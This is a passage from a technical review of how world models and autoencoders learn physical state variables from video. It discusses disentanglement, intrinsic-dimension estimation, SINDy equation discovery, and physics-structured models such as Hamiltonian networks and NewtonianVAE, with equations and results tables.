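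CausalDreamer applies these four categories to an existing world model with 350 million parameters, built like Dreamer 4. That model's frozen autoencoder turns each frame into 64 vectors of 64 numbers. Jha and colleagues train four networks that each take all 4,096 numbers as input and output a group of 1,024. Only the two groups meant for controllable content receive the action, and a reward predictor uses only the two groups meant for reward-relevant content. The four groups together must reconstruct the original latent. Jha and colleagues then fine-tune the dynamics model to predict the new groups.

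They tested planning on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 an expert:

| Tasks | Original model | CausalDreamer |
|---|---|---|
| Ten tasks from the training data | 0.175 | 0.199 |
| Six variants with a new background, object or maze | 0.246 | 0.307 |
| Four new environments | 0.028 | −0.055 |

A control model with the same amount of extra training, but without the four groups, scored 0.167 on the ten training tasks, so extra training alone does not seem to explain the gain, though the control ran on only half the seeds. Most of the gain comes from a single task, in which a robot finger turns an object. Without that task, the averages would be 0.187 and 0.195. Jha and colleagues report no significance tests. CausalDreamer also did worse on all three variants with a new maze.

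They also changed only the background of a scene and measured which latents responded. In two tasks, 79% and 74% of the change fell into the groups meant for content that does not affect the reward. In the original latent, the change was spread almost evenly. This supports the separation by reward, although the training objective does not stop reward-relevant information from also entering the other groups.

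Jha and colleagues did not test whether their model separates controllable from uncontrollable content, and its design gives little reason to expect that it does. The networks for uncontrollable content receive the whole frame but not the action, so they can still encode the pose of the robot that the agent controls.

Hua, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SplitJEPA*, use matched pairs instead of actions and rewards. Their theory starts from the Gaussian world of the previous section, in which a JEPA recovers the state up to a rotation or reflection $Q$. They divide the state into an invariant part $s_I$, which both members of a matched pair share, and a variant part $s_V$, which can differ. The latents then have two blocks:

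$$h_I = Q_{II}\,s_I + Q_{IV}\,s_V, \qquad h_V = Q_{VI}\,s_I + Q_{VV}\,s_V.$$

Within a matched pair, $h_I$ differs by $Q_{IV}\,\Delta s_V$, where $\Delta s_V$ is the difference in the variant part of the state. Training penalises the difference in $h_I$. If the pairs together cover every direction in which $s_V$ can change, the penalty reaches zero only when $Q_{IV} = 0$. The rows of $Q$ are perpendicular and have length 1, so $Q_{II}$ must then be a rotation or reflection. Its columns therefore have length 1, as do the full columns of $Q$, so $Q_{VI}$ is also zero and each block of latents depends on only one part of the state.

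When training is imperfect, the result depends on how much the pairs vary. If the average squared disagreement is $\varepsilon$ and the mean squared change in every direction of $s_V$ is at least $\mu$, the size of $Q_{IV}$ is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\mu}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 0.1 if $\mu = 1$, but it rises to 1 if $\mu = 0.01$, which would allow a variant quantity to move entirely into the invariant block.

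Hua and colleagues tested this on simulated data that satisfied the Gaussian assumption, using the same frozen encoder throughout. With matched pairs, the invariant block recovered its part of the state at an R-squared of 0.998, compared with 0.961 for LeJEPA without matched pairs and 0.713 with shuffled pairs. The matched pairs clearly helped, but LeJEPA without them still did better than one would expect if an arbitrary rotation had mixed its blocks.

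They also trained robot policies to imitate successful demonstrations of pushing a cube. When the camera moved, the policy that used only the invariant block succeeded in 71.5% of trials, compared with 25.0% for LeJEPA. For picking up a cube, the figures were 30.3% and 10.0%. Policies that received both the invariant and variant blocks did about as well, with 75.3% for pushing and 27.7% for picking up. The gain may therefore come mainly from training on matched pairs, although in theory it should come from ignoring the variant block.

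Matched pairs could in principle separate a pendulum's angle from its velocity. Two short clips that end in the same image but show different motion share the angle and differ in velocity. With one quantity in each block, only the sign would remain ambiguous. However, the theorem does not cover this case because it still assumes that the coordinates change independently, which a pendulum violates.

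## Can a model discover the state variables and equations of a system?

Disentanglement methods look for separate factors, but the designer still chooses how many latents the model has. Other methods try to estimate from video how many state variables a system has and which equations they obey. For filmed pendulums, the estimated number is roughly correct. The variables are harder to name, partly because each training run can find different ones. Preferring coordinates with short equations narrows the choice, but several coordinate systems can give equally short equations.

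### Counting the variables in a video

Two colour frames of 128 by 128 pixels hold 98,304 numbers. If the frames show a swinging pendulum, its angle and angular velocity determine all of these numbers. The possible pairs of frames therefore form a two-dimensional surface in the space of all image pairs. The dimension of this surface is the system's intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of variables that describe its state.

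Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, estimated this dimension in a study that *Nature Computational Science* published in 2022. (The first author is not the Chen of the β-TCVAE.) Their method has three steps:

1. Train an autoencoder to turn two successive frames into the next two, with a latent vector of 64 or 8,192 numbers in between.
2. Estimate the dimension of the surface on which these latent vectors lie.
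3. Train a second autoencoder to compress the latent vectors into that many numbers, called neural state variables, and to reconstruct the latent vectors from them.

A single autoencoder would be simpler, but its predictions broke down when they shrank its latent vector directly to the intrinsic dimension.

The second step uses a method by Levina and Bickel, which measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the radius around a point gives 4 times as many neighbours on a two-dimensional surface and 16 times as many on a four-dimensional one. Let $T_j$ be the distance from a latent vector to its $j$-th nearest neighbour. If the dimension is $d$, the average of $\log(T_k/T_j)$ over the neighbours closer than the $k$-th is about $1/d$. The estimate is therefore

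$$\hat d = \left[\frac{1}{k-2}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{T_k}{T_j}\right]^{-1},$$

averaged over all latent vectors. Chen and colleagues compared it with the known number of variables for six systems:

| System | Source | Known number | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc moving in a circle | Simulation | 2 | 2.19 |
| Spiral wave in a chemical reaction | Simulation | 2 | 2.16 |
| Pendulum | Simulation | 2 | 2.05 |
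| Double pendulum | Real video | 4 | 4.71 |
| Swing stick (a desk toy with two sticks) | Real video | 4 | 4.89 |
| Double pendulum with a spring as its upper arm | Simulation | 6 | 5.34 |

Rounding to the nearest whole number would give 5 for each of the last three systems, which is wrong for all three. Chen and colleagues instead round to the nearest even number, because positions and velocities come in pairs. This gives the right answers, but it relies on knowing that the system is mechanical. A cooling cup of coffee, for example, needs only one variable, its temperature.

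The estimate also counts anything that varies across the data. The disc's speed is constant within each video and counts as a variable only because it differs between videos. If the lighting also differed between videos, the count would rise to three.

### The right number of variables, but no names

The neural state variables contain much of the physical state. For the double pendulum, Chen and colleagues trained a small nonlinear network to predict the physical state from the four variables, using labels for 30% of the data. Its errors were about 10 degrees for each arm's angle, and 88 and 127 degrees per second for the angular velocities. Using the first four principal components of the 64-number latent vectors instead gave errors of about 17 degrees, and 197 and 322 degrees per second.

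Naming the individual variables was much harder. According to Columbia Engineering (2022), two of the four loosely matched the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with angular and linear velocities, kinetic and potential energies, and various combinations, but nothing matched well. Each time they restarted the training, they got the same number of variables but different ones.

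This is because the second autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct the latent vectors, which leaves the choice of coordinates as free as in the world models described earlier. Comparing the variables with known quantities one at a time will therefore usually fail, even if the four variables together determine every velocity.

Using the fewest possible variables can even make it impossible to name them. Four variables can describe a double pendulum whose arms both swing all the way round, but, as with the single pendulum earlier, they cannot give each angle its own coordinate. An engineer who wants readable variables would need six: a cosine, a sine and an angular velocity for each arm.

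Some surfaces need more coordinates than they have dimensions. A sphere, for example, is two-dimensional but needs three coordinates. *Data-driven discovery of intrinsic dynamics* (Floryan, 2021) covers the surface with overlapping patches and learns separate coordinates for each one. Each patch then needs only as many coordinates as the surface has dimensions, but the meaning of a coordinate can change from one patch to the next. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) keeps the two autoencoders and also requires the variables to change smoothly over time. This rules out sudden jumps, but the variables could still be a smooth distortion of position and velocity.

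The variables improve long predictions even without names. When Chen and colleagues fed predictions for the double pendulums back into the first autoencoder, the images soon became blurred or showed only the background. Passing every prediction through the neural state variables kept the images clear. With four variables, the model has no extra dimensions in which to encode an image that no pendulum could produce.

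A clear image can still show the pendulum in the wrong place, and compressing the latent vector to four variables made each step less accurate. The best results came from alternating three to six steps through the large latent vector with one step through the four-variable one.

### A bottleneck that only has to answer questions

SciNet, the network in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (2018), only has to store what it needs to answer questions about an experiment, whereas a video autoencoder has to store whatever it needs to reconstruct the images. *Physicist's Journeys Through the AI World* (2019) explains that an encoder compresses the experimental data into a few numbers. A second network then receives only these numbers and a question.

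The questions determine what the network has to store. If the data describe a pendulum's motion and the network must predict where the pendulum will be at a given time, it needs the pendulum's mass only if some questions are about the effect of a motor. Similarly, Tan and colleagues found that a model began to encode stiffness when they made it predict touch. But someone has to choose the questions, which takes some idea of what matters. Answering questions also determines which coordinates the network uses no better than reconstructing images does.

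Researchers can estimate how many numbers SciNet needs by adding latent neurons until its answers stop improving, but this can overcount. A pure state of a qubit, the simplest quantum system, is a point on a sphere, so two numbers describe it. *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* reports that a third neuron still improves the answers slightly, because neural networks cannot represent discontinuous functions. Angles cause the same problem for autoencoders.

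### Searching for coordinates with a short law

Unlike these methods, the autoencoder in *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations* (Champion, Lusch and colleagues, 2019) requires its variables to follow a simple law. The method builds on SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), which starts from a library of candidate terms, such as $1$, $z$, $z^2$ and $\sin z$, and looks for an equation that uses only a few of them.

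Let $\Theta(z)$ be the list of candidate terms and $\Xi$ a matrix of coefficients, so that the latent dynamics are $\dot z = \Xi\,\Theta(z)$. With $z = \mathrm{enc}(x)$, the loss for each image is

$$\|x-\mathrm{dec}(z)\|^2 + \lambda_1\big\|\dot x - \mathrm{dec}'(z)\,\Xi\,\Theta(z)\big\|^2 + \lambda_2\big\|\mathrm{enc}'(x)\,\dot x - \Xi\,\Theta(z)\big\|^2 + \lambda_3\|\Xi\|_1,$$

where $\dot x$ is the rate at which the pixels change, and $\mathrm{enc}'$ and $\mathrm{dec}'$ are the matrices of derivatives of the encoder and decoder.

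- The $\lambda_1$ term compares the true change in the pixels with the change that the equation implies.
- The $\lambda_2$ term makes the same comparison in the latent space. Shrinking all the latents reduces it without making the equation any better, whereas the $\lambda_1$ term doesn't depend on the latents' scale.
- The $\lambda_3$ term adds up the absolute values of the coefficients, which pushes unnecessary ones towards zero.

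Every 500 passes through the data, the method permanently deletes every term whose coefficient is below 0.1 in absolute value. At the end, it trains the remaining terms without the $\lambda_3$ penalty, which would keep their coefficients too small.

Champion and colleagues tested this on a simulated video of a pendulum, shown only as a blurred spot at its centre of mass. The model had one latent coordinate, $z$, and the equation predicted its acceleration $\ddot z$ from $z$ and $\dot z$. The model found the correct law, $\ddot z = -\sin z$ in units where $g/L = 1$, in five of ten training runs.

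Before training the model, however, the researchers had already settled several of the questions that make latent states hard to interpret. They specified that there was one coordinate, $z$, and that its acceleration followed a law. Velocity was therefore defined as the rate of change of $z$, so training could not mix position and velocity. The library also had to contain $\sin z$ for the model to find the exact law.

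The requirement did help to choose the coordinate. The table shows the equation of motion for four coordinates that describe the same pendulum equally well, provided that it never swings over the top:

| Latent coordinate $z$ | Equation of motion |
|---|---|
| Angle from the hanging position | $\ddot z = -\sin z$ |
| Angle from the upright position | $\ddot z = \sin z$ |
| Twice the angle from the hanging position | $\ddot z = -2\sin(z/2)$ |
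| Horizontal position, for swings below 90 degrees | $\ddot z = -z\sqrt{1-z^2} - z\dot z^2/(1-z^2)$ |

An ordinary autoencoder might well learn the horizontal position, which is easy to compute from the pixels. If the library contains $\sin z$ but not $\sin(z/2)$, only the first two coordinates give an exact law with a single term. Preferring a short law therefore picks out the angle and its unit, radians, but not whether zero means hanging or upright, or which direction is positive.

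The method also needs data with very little noise, because it calculates velocities and accelerations from the images, which magnifies small errors in position. Champion and colleagues list noise as a limitation. *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (2026) adds a network that separates the noise from the signal, and *Bayesian autoencoders for data-driven discovery of coordinates, governing equations and fundamental constants* (2022) develops a Bayesian version of the method.

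### Several coordinate systems can be equally simple

Another experiment by Champion and colleagues used the Lorenz system, three equations with chaotic solutions. They turned its three variables and their cubes into 128 observed numbers and trained the model to recover the equations. The best of the shortest models had seven terms, as many as the true system, but different equations:

| True equations | Equations that the model found |
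|---|---|
| $\dot z_1 = -10z_1 + 10z_2$ | $\dot z_1 = -10.0z_1 - 10.9z_2$ |
| $\dot z_2 = 28z_1 - z_2 - z_1z_3$ | $\dot z_2 = -0.9z_2 + 9.6z_1z_3$ |
| $\dot z_3 = -2.67z_3 + z_1z_2$ | $\dot z_3 = -7.1 - 2.7z_3 - 3.1z_1z_2$ |

The two systems are nearly the same in different coordinates. Champion and colleagues rescaled $z_2$ and $z_3$, reversed the sign of $z_2$ and moved the zero point of $z_3$. This removed the constant $-7.1$ from the third equation and restored the missing $z_1$ term in the second. The result had the same form as the Lorenz equations, with similar coefficients apart from an arbitrary scale. But the researchers knew which form they were looking for, and they could not have chosen between the two versions by counting terms.

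Training doesn't always find the shortest equations either. Of ten runs on the Lorenz data, two produced models with seven terms, two produced ten, one produced eleven, and five produced fifteen or more. The ten-term models had the lowest error, so choosing the seven-term model meant accepting a slightly worse fit for simpler equations.

Sometimes the shortest equations are not in the variables that an engineer wants. Suppose two equal carts stand between two walls, with identical springs joining each cart to its wall and to the other cart. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be their distances from their resting positions. In suitable units, they obey

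$$\ddot x_1 = -2x_1 + x_2, \qquad \ddot x_2 = x_1 - 2x_2.$$

Their sum $s = x_1+x_2$ and difference $q = x_1-x_2$ obey

$$\ddot s = -s, \qquad \ddot q = -3q.$$

The second pair of equations has two terms instead of four, so a search for short equations would select the sum and the difference. Physicists call these coordinates normal modes, which are useful for calculating vibrations. But an engineer who needs to keep the first cart away from the wall would have to calculate its position from both coordinates.

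### A 2026 world model with explicit dynamics

The methods above don't include an agent's actions. Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026), in *world2vec*, apply similar ideas to a world model that does. Their encoder reads three frames, and their dynamics model predicts a rate of change instead of the next latent state:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \Delta t\, f(z_t, a_t).$$

Training uses no decoder or reward, and compares up to 40 successive predictions with the latents encoded from the actual frames. To prevent collapse, one version pushes the latents of different observations apart, while the other pushes their distribution towards a Gaussian. The function $f$ can be a neural network or a sum of library terms as in SINDy. Schmidt and colleagues used a neural network for images, so the image experiments produced no readable equations.

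They tested Pendulum, Reacher and CartPole, the same three kinds of simulated task that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used. The table shows latent rollout consistency (LRC) after one second, averaged over the tasks, and the reward for each task, out of a maximum of 1,000.

| Model | LRC, % | Pendulum | Reacher | CartPole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 52.3 | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 15.5 | 911 | 744 | 894 |
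| LeWorldModel | 0.0 | 5 | 69 | 171 |
| world2vec, contrastive | 97.7 | 826 | 895 | 232 |
| world2vec, Gaussian | 96.1 | 434 | 570 | 221 |

world2vec predicted its latents far better than the other models, and its contrastive version solved two of the three tasks. It learned from 200,000 frames of random actions and planned towards an image of the goal, while DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned from rewards and up to a million steps of their own experience. That makes the rewards on Pendulum and Reacher remarkable, but it also means that the LRC comparison favours world2vec, since the test episodes were random too.

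The LeWorldModel row for Reacher has a similar problem, because that model was trained on a different data set. When Schmidt and colleagues trained it on the same Reacher data as world2vec, its LRC rose to 95.2%, but its reward was only 21. They suggest that planning led the model into situations that random actions rarely produce, where its predictions were poor.

Two other measures, retrieval and the state score, help explain why CartPole remained unsolved despite the high LRC. Retrieval is the percentage of cases in which the predicted latent is closer to the true future than to any of 512 other candidates. The state score is the R-squared of a nonlinear probe for the physical state, in percent. Each cell gives the contrastive version first and the Gaussian version second.

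| Task | LRC, % | Retrieval, % | State score, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 93.6 / 90.2 | 87.7 / 85.5 | 97.7 / 98.3 |
| Reacher | 97.8 / 98.7 | 98.6 / 98.1 | 96.3 / 94.7 |
| CartPole | 95.2 / 88.9 | 38.7 / 37.0 | 79.8 / 38.9 |

These LRC values weight all latent coordinates equally, so they differ from the averages above. On CartPole, the Gaussian version predicted its own latents well, but a probe could recover little of the physical state from them. The encoder seems to be the main obstacle. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced the images with nonlinear mixtures of the cart's position and the pole's angle, both versions solved the task, with rewards of about 700 to 850.

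Predicting further ahead during training also made the state easier to recover on two tasks. With the contrastive version, the state score on Reacher rose from 70.0% with one-step training to 96.3% with ten steps. On CartPole, it rose from 64.4% with one step to 86.6% with twenty. The score on Pendulum was about 97% or more regardless of the number of steps.

Separate training runs of world2vec learned nearly the same latents, up to a linear map and a shift. A fitted map of this kind predicted one run's latents from another's with an average R-squared of over 95%. This is more agreement than Chen and colleagues found between their neural state variables, but runs can agree without being accurate. In the Gaussian version's CartPole runs, the R-squared between runs was 97%, although the state score was only 38.9%.

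Schmidt and colleagues tried to recover equations from 71 simulated chaotic systems, without images or actions. They used a fixed nonlinear network to turn the true variables into 50 observed numbers, and gave the model a library of polynomials with the correct maximum degree. Without random disturbances in the motion, the median R-squared for recovering the true variables with a linear map was about 0.7. With the strongest disturbances it was 0.97, as the theory of recovery without labels predicts.

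They show the recovered equations for one system, Sprott A, which they chose from the ten systems with the best predictions because its training runs agreed most closely. To compare these equations with the true ones, they used the true states to find the linear map from the latents to the physical variables, then rewrote the equations in those variables and removed small coefficients. The true system has three variables and five terms. The same law could have as many as 30 terms in the model's own coordinates, where the variables are linearly mixed. A researcher without the true states would still have to find the coordinates in which the law has few terms.

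## What does building physics into the model achieve?

The previous section covered searches for equations in whatever coordinates training produced. A designer can also restrict the model before training to rule out some coordinates. The effect depends on which part of the model is restricted. An encoder or decoder that works in image coordinates ties the latents directly to positions. Latent dynamics that conserve energy, the best-known kind of built-in physics, still allow latents that mix position and momentum.

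### An encoder that outputs image coordinates

An ordinary encoder ends in a layer that can output any numbers. Finn, Tan and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Spatial Autoencoders for Visuomotor Learning*, replaced it with a layer that outputs only places in the image. Their encoder first computes several maps, called channels, each showing how strongly a learned pattern responds at every location. Let $a_{cij}$ be the response of channel $c$ at row $i$ and column $j$. The model turns each map into weights that add up to 1, then takes the average position:

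$$s_{cij} = \frac{e^{a_{cij}/\alpha}}{\sum_{i',j'} e^{a_{ci'j'}/\alpha}}, \qquad f_c = \Big(\sum_{i,j} i\,s_{cij},\ \sum_{i,j} j\,s_{cij}\Big).$$

The learned number $\alpha$ sets how sharply the weights concentrate on the strongest response. Sixteen channels give 16 points, or 32 latent numbers. *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (2015) had already used this operation, the spatial soft-argmax, in a network that outputs motor torques. Finn and colleagues used it in an autoencoder, which needs no labels.

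A convolutional network responds to a pattern in much the same way wherever the pattern appears. If a block moves to the right, the peak in its channel and the latent point move with it, so the encoding can't distort the block's position. For a pendulum, a point on the rod's tip gives the sine and cosine of the angle, up to scale, which together represent the angle around the full circle without a jump.

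The link between a channel's point and an object's position fails when the channel's weights are spread over several objects. For example, a channel that responds equally to two identical blocks, at columns 10 and 50, outputs column 30, where there may be nothing. A channel also outputs a point when its object is hidden. Finn and colleagues therefore use a point only if at least 95% of the channel's weight lies close to it. Otherwise, they estimate the point's position from its earlier motion.

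The model learned to reconstruct a small greyscale version of each frame, with a penalty on sudden changes in the points' velocities. A real robot then used these points to learn to push a Lego block. It left the block 0.9 cm from the goal on average, compared with 4.6 cm without vision and 5.1 cm without the velocity penalty. A more conventional autoencoder, also with 32 latents, reconstructed the images better (an error of 5.29 compared with 6.01), but its controller became unstable.

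These experiments tested control and did not measure how closely the points followed the objects. Some points tracked changes in lighting, and the controller became unstable unless these points were removed. Each latent is known to be a position in the image, but someone still has to look at the images to find out what it tracks.

### A decoder that draws an object at a given position

An ordinary decoder can interpret a pair of coordinates in any way it likes, so changing the vertical coordinate may also move the object sideways. Jaques, Burke and Hospedales (2019), in *Physics-as-Inverse-Graphics*, prevent this with a decoder that has a learned picture of each object, its template, and a fixed rule for placing it. For an object that moves without turning, the rule is

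$$\hat{x}(u) = c(u - p),$$

where $\hat{x}(u)$ is the colour at location $u$, $c$ is the template and $p$ is the object's latent position. Adding 3 pixels to $p$ moves the drawn object by exactly 3 pixels. The full rule also covers rotation and size, and learned masks determine which object is in front.

Between the encoder and the decoder is a physics engine, a program that contains the equations of motion but not all of their constants. The encoder finds the objects' positions in the first few frames, a small network estimates their velocities, and the engine calculates the later positions. Training compares the drawn frames with the real ones, without labels for positions or velocities. The constants came out close to their true values:

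| Simulated system | Unknown constants | True | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two balls joined by a spring | Two spring constants | 4.0 and 6.0 | 4.26 and 6.17 |
| Two handwritten digits joined by a spring, on a photograph | Two spring constants | 2.0 and 12.0 | 2.18 and 12.24 |
| Three balls that attract each other | Strength of gravity | 60.0 | 65.7 |
| The same three balls | Mass | 1.0 | 0.95 |
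| Pendulum with a motor | Gravity and motor strength | 10.0 and 1.0 | 9.95 and 0.99 |

The drawing rule fixes each ball's position only up to a constant offset. Shifting the template by some distance and the latent position by the opposite distance leaves the picture unchanged, so $p$ need not be the ball's centre. The forces between the three balls depend on the distances between their latent positions, so the engine would calculate wrong forces if each ball had a different offset. An offset shared by all three leaves these distances unchanged, so it remains possible.

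An experiment on the three balls fits this explanation. When Jaques and colleagues trained all parts together, the prediction error was 1.39. The error was 28.1 when the encoder and decoder learned only from reconstructing individual frames, which cannot reveal the offsets. With an ordinary decoder, it was 30.9.

Unlike PlaNet, the model represents gravity as an explicit number, which a researcher can change. The pendulum controller worked over a wide range of gravities without retraining, and could hold the pendulum at angles other than upright.

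The method assumes a still background and objects that look different from each other. According to *IRIS* (2026), a benchmark of real videos (not the Atari model of the same name), relying on frame reconstruction also limits such methods to objects that shift and rotate.

### One known constant to set the scale

Suppose an object falls from rest, with height $h$ and $\ddot h = -g$. If the latent is $z = ch$ for some positive constant $c$, then

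$$\ddot z = -cg.$$

An ordinary decoder can undo the factor $c$, so a model with learned gravity fits the video equally well whether its latent is in metres with a gravity of 9.81 or in half-metres with a gravity of 19.62. Choosing between the two requires a constant known from another source.

A decoder that draws objects at latent positions sets $c$, but in pixels rather than metres. If a falling object stays at the same distance from the camera and accelerates at 314 pixels per second squared, the known gravitational acceleration of 9.81 m/s² gives a scale of 32 pixels per metre. This calculation also requires the time between frames. If the model assumes twice the true interval, it estimates a quarter of the true acceleration.

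Some constants appear in the equations only in combination. In the three-ball system, the acceleration depends on the strength of gravity times the other balls' masses. Jaques and colleagues therefore fixed the masses when learning gravity, and fixed gravity when learning the mass. Likewise, the motion of a free pendulum determines only gravity divided by length, so the estimate of 9.95 depends on the length assumed in the equation.

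### Dynamics that conserve energy

Other models do not require the designer to know the equations. They assume only that the equations have the form that Hamilton gave to mechanics in the 19th century. A system has positions $q$ and momenta $p$, and a single function $H(q,p)$, usually the total energy, determines how they change:

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}.$$

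It follows that $H$ never changes, because

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial q}\frac{\partial H}{\partial p} - \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\frac{\partial H}{\partial q} = 0.$$

A network that predicts the rates of change directly makes small errors, which can make a simulated frictionless pendulum gain or lose energy over a long prediction. *Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski, 2019) instead trained a network to output the single number $H$ and calculated the motion from the derivatives of $H$. The predictions then conserve the learned $H$, apart from numerical error, although the learned $H$ may differ slightly from the true energy.

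Most experiments in "Hamiltonian Neural Networks" used measured positions and momenta, but one used images of a simulated pendulum that swung up to 30 degrees to either side. The encoder read two successive frames and output two latents. An additional loss pushed the second latent towards the change in the first between frames. (The paper prints this change with the opposite sign. Hamilton's equations still hold with that sign if $H$ is minus the energy.) The Hamiltonian model fitted the test data about as well as an unrestricted one, with losses of 0.018 and 0.017 respectively. Over long predictions, its energy error was 0.00015, compared with 0.0093 for the unrestricted model.

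This success depended on easy data. *Hamiltonian Generative Networks* (Toth, Jaegle and colleagues, 2019) tested the earlier model on generated videos of four systems, including a pendulum with a wider range of swings. The learned $H$ often collapsed to zero, and the model predicted a single still image. The paper's new model, HGN, infers a starting state from a sequence of frames and calculates all later states from $H$. Its decoder receives only $q$, because a single image does not show momentum. For a mass on a spring, HGN's squared pixel error on test videos was 0.0006, compared with 0.0104 for the earlier model. For two bodies orbiting each other, HGN's error was 0.0016, compared with 0.0079.

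The method used to step through time also affects the energy. For $H = (q^2+p^2)/2$, adding the state's rate of change times a time step $\Delta$ to the state multiplies the energy by $1+\Delta^2$ at each step. With HGN's step of 0.125, the energy would grow by 59% in 30 steps, even if $H$ were exactly right. HGN avoids this growth with the leapfrog method, which updates positions and momenta in turn.

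HGN's latent state is a 4 by 4 grid with 16 positions and 16 momenta in each cell, so it has 512 numbers even for a pendulum. Toth and colleagues write that they assign half of the units to position "arbitrarily". *SyMetric* (2021), which measures the quality of Hamiltonian dynamics learned from images, later improved HGN significantly with several changes, including replacing the grid with a plain vector.

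### Which coordinates does a Hamiltonian allow?

For a pendulum with small swings, in suitable units, $H = (q^2+p^2)/2$. Hamilton's equations give $dq/dt = p$ and $dp/dt = -q$. Now define

$$Q = \frac{q+p}{\sqrt2}, \qquad P = \frac{p-q}{\sqrt2}.$$

Then

$$\frac{dQ}{dt} = \frac{p-q}{\sqrt2} = P, \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = \frac{-q-p}{\sqrt2} = -Q, \qquad \frac{Q^2+P^2}{2} = \frac{q^2+p^2}{2}.$$

The new variables obey the same equations and have the same energy, but each mixes position with momentum, as in the 45-degree rotation from the earlier pendulum example. The extra loss used by Greydanus and colleagues does not exclude this rotation, because $P$ is still the rate of change of $Q$. The twist from that example also satisfies Hamilton's equations, since it rotates all points on a given circular path by the same angle. A model could therefore conserve energy perfectly while a linear probe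 could hardly recover the position.

The rotated variables are the position and momentum that the pendulum will have an eighth of a period later. In any system with unchanging laws and no outside influence, the state a fixed time ahead obeys the same equations as the present state. A latent state that is a fixed time ahead of the video can therefore satisfy a Hamiltonian model even for large swings, if the decoder receives both position and momentum and can work out the present image from them.

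HGN's decoder receives only $q$, which would exclude the rotation if $q$ were a single number. The sum of position and momentum does not determine the pendulum's angle, so the decoder could not draw the image. Extra units make mixing possible again. Suppose that the model has two position units,

$$Q_1 = \frac{q+p}{\sqrt2}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{q-p}{\sqrt2},$$

and that their rates of change serve as the momenta. Both units satisfy $\ddot Q = -Q$, so the Hamiltonian form still holds, and the decoder can recover $q$ by adding them. HGN has 256 position units.

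### Tying velocities and actions to positions

Jaques, Burke and Hospedales (2020), in *NewtonianVAE*, exclude these mixtures by giving the encoder no say over velocity. The encoder reads one frame and outputs a position $x_t$. The velocity is the difference $v_t = (x_t - x_{t-1})/\Delta t$, and the model predicts

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + \Delta t\,(A x_t + B v_t + C a_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \Delta t\, v_{t+1}.$$

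The matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ are diagonal, so each coordinate has its own action. The entries of $C$ are positive, so a positive action always pushes its coordinate in the positive direction. The entries of $B$ are negative, as they would be for friction.

For a mass on a plane with one motor per axis, the true law is $\ddot x = Ca$. If the latents are $z = Mx$ for some constant matrix $M$, they obey $\ddot z = MCa$. The model requires $MC$ to be diagonal and positive. Since $C$ is already diagonal and positive, $M$ must be too. This excludes rotated axes, swapped axes and reversed signs, leaving only an unknown scale for each axis.

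The actual model is less strict because a neural network computes $A$, $B$ and $C$ from the current position, velocity and action. They can therefore vary in ways that fit a curved latent such as $x + x^3$, so the design encourages the right coordinates but does not guarantee them.

Jaques and colleagues tested NewtonianVAE on a simulated mass in a plane, an arm with two joints and a more realistic robot arm. In plots, its latents follow the true positions or joint angles in all three. They then applied a simple controller, whose action is proportional to the difference between the goal's latent position and the current one. This worked only with NewtonianVAE. A version with unrestricted full matrices failed, although its latents for the mass also looked orderly. If the latent axes are turned by 90 degrees, for example, this controller pushes the mass sideways instead of towards the goal.

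A controller built from several proportional controllers learned from a single demonstration to touch three balls in order, earning the maximum reward of 3. A recurrent network trained on the same latents earned 0.81. With 100 demonstrations, both earned 3, but when noise disturbed the actions, the combined controller earned 2.06 and the recurrent network earned 1.23.

The method depends on each action driving its own coordinate. Jaques and colleagues also limited the arm's first joint to 160 degrees in either direction, because a single latent cannot represent a full circle. Taking the difference between two positions magnifies errors, as in the earlier cart example.

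### Do models with built-in mechanics predict better?

*Which priors matter?* (Botev, Jaegle and colleagues, 2021) is the largest comparison in this area, with 17 data sets. It included HGN and a model based on Lagrangian mechanics, which describes the same motions with positions and velocities rather than positions and momenta. It compared these mainly with a neural ODE, a network that outputs the latents' rate of change without any physical form. One version was trained to predict forwards in time and another to predict both forwards and backwards. The comparison also included a discrete model that predicts the change from one step to the next.

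The models trained on 60 predicted frames and then had to predict sequences of 256 to 1,000. The score is the fraction of the sequence before the squared pixel error first exceeds 0.025. The column for built-in mechanics gives the better of the Hamiltonian and Lagrangian models:

| Data | Built-in mechanics | Neural ODE, forwards | Neural ODE, both directions | Discrete changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
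| Mass on a spring | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pendulum | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Double pendulum | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Two orbiting bodies | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Mass on a spring, with friction and varied colours | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 0.94 |

The neural ODE trained in both directions predicted best on 11 of the 17 data sets. Small differences mean little because scores varied a lot between test sequences. For example, the pendulum's score of 0.45 has a standard deviation of 0.32. But the gap for the orbiting bodies is large, even though energy is conserved in that system. Botev and colleagues call the weaker results of the physics-based models an open problem. They also found that when these models did learn a system well, their long predictions were more consistent.

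Built-in mechanics helps much more when the model receives the true state rather than images. In *A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics*, Kemunto, Gaba and Tewe (2026) trained a Hamiltonian network and an ordinary one of the same size on the same pendulum trajectories. After about 16 periods, the Hamiltonian network's energy drift was 42 times lower and its squared trajectory error 15.8 times lower. The contrast is only suggestive because the two studies use different baselines, but it fits the idea that the hard part of learning from images is finding suitable coordinates, and that conserving energy does little to help with this.

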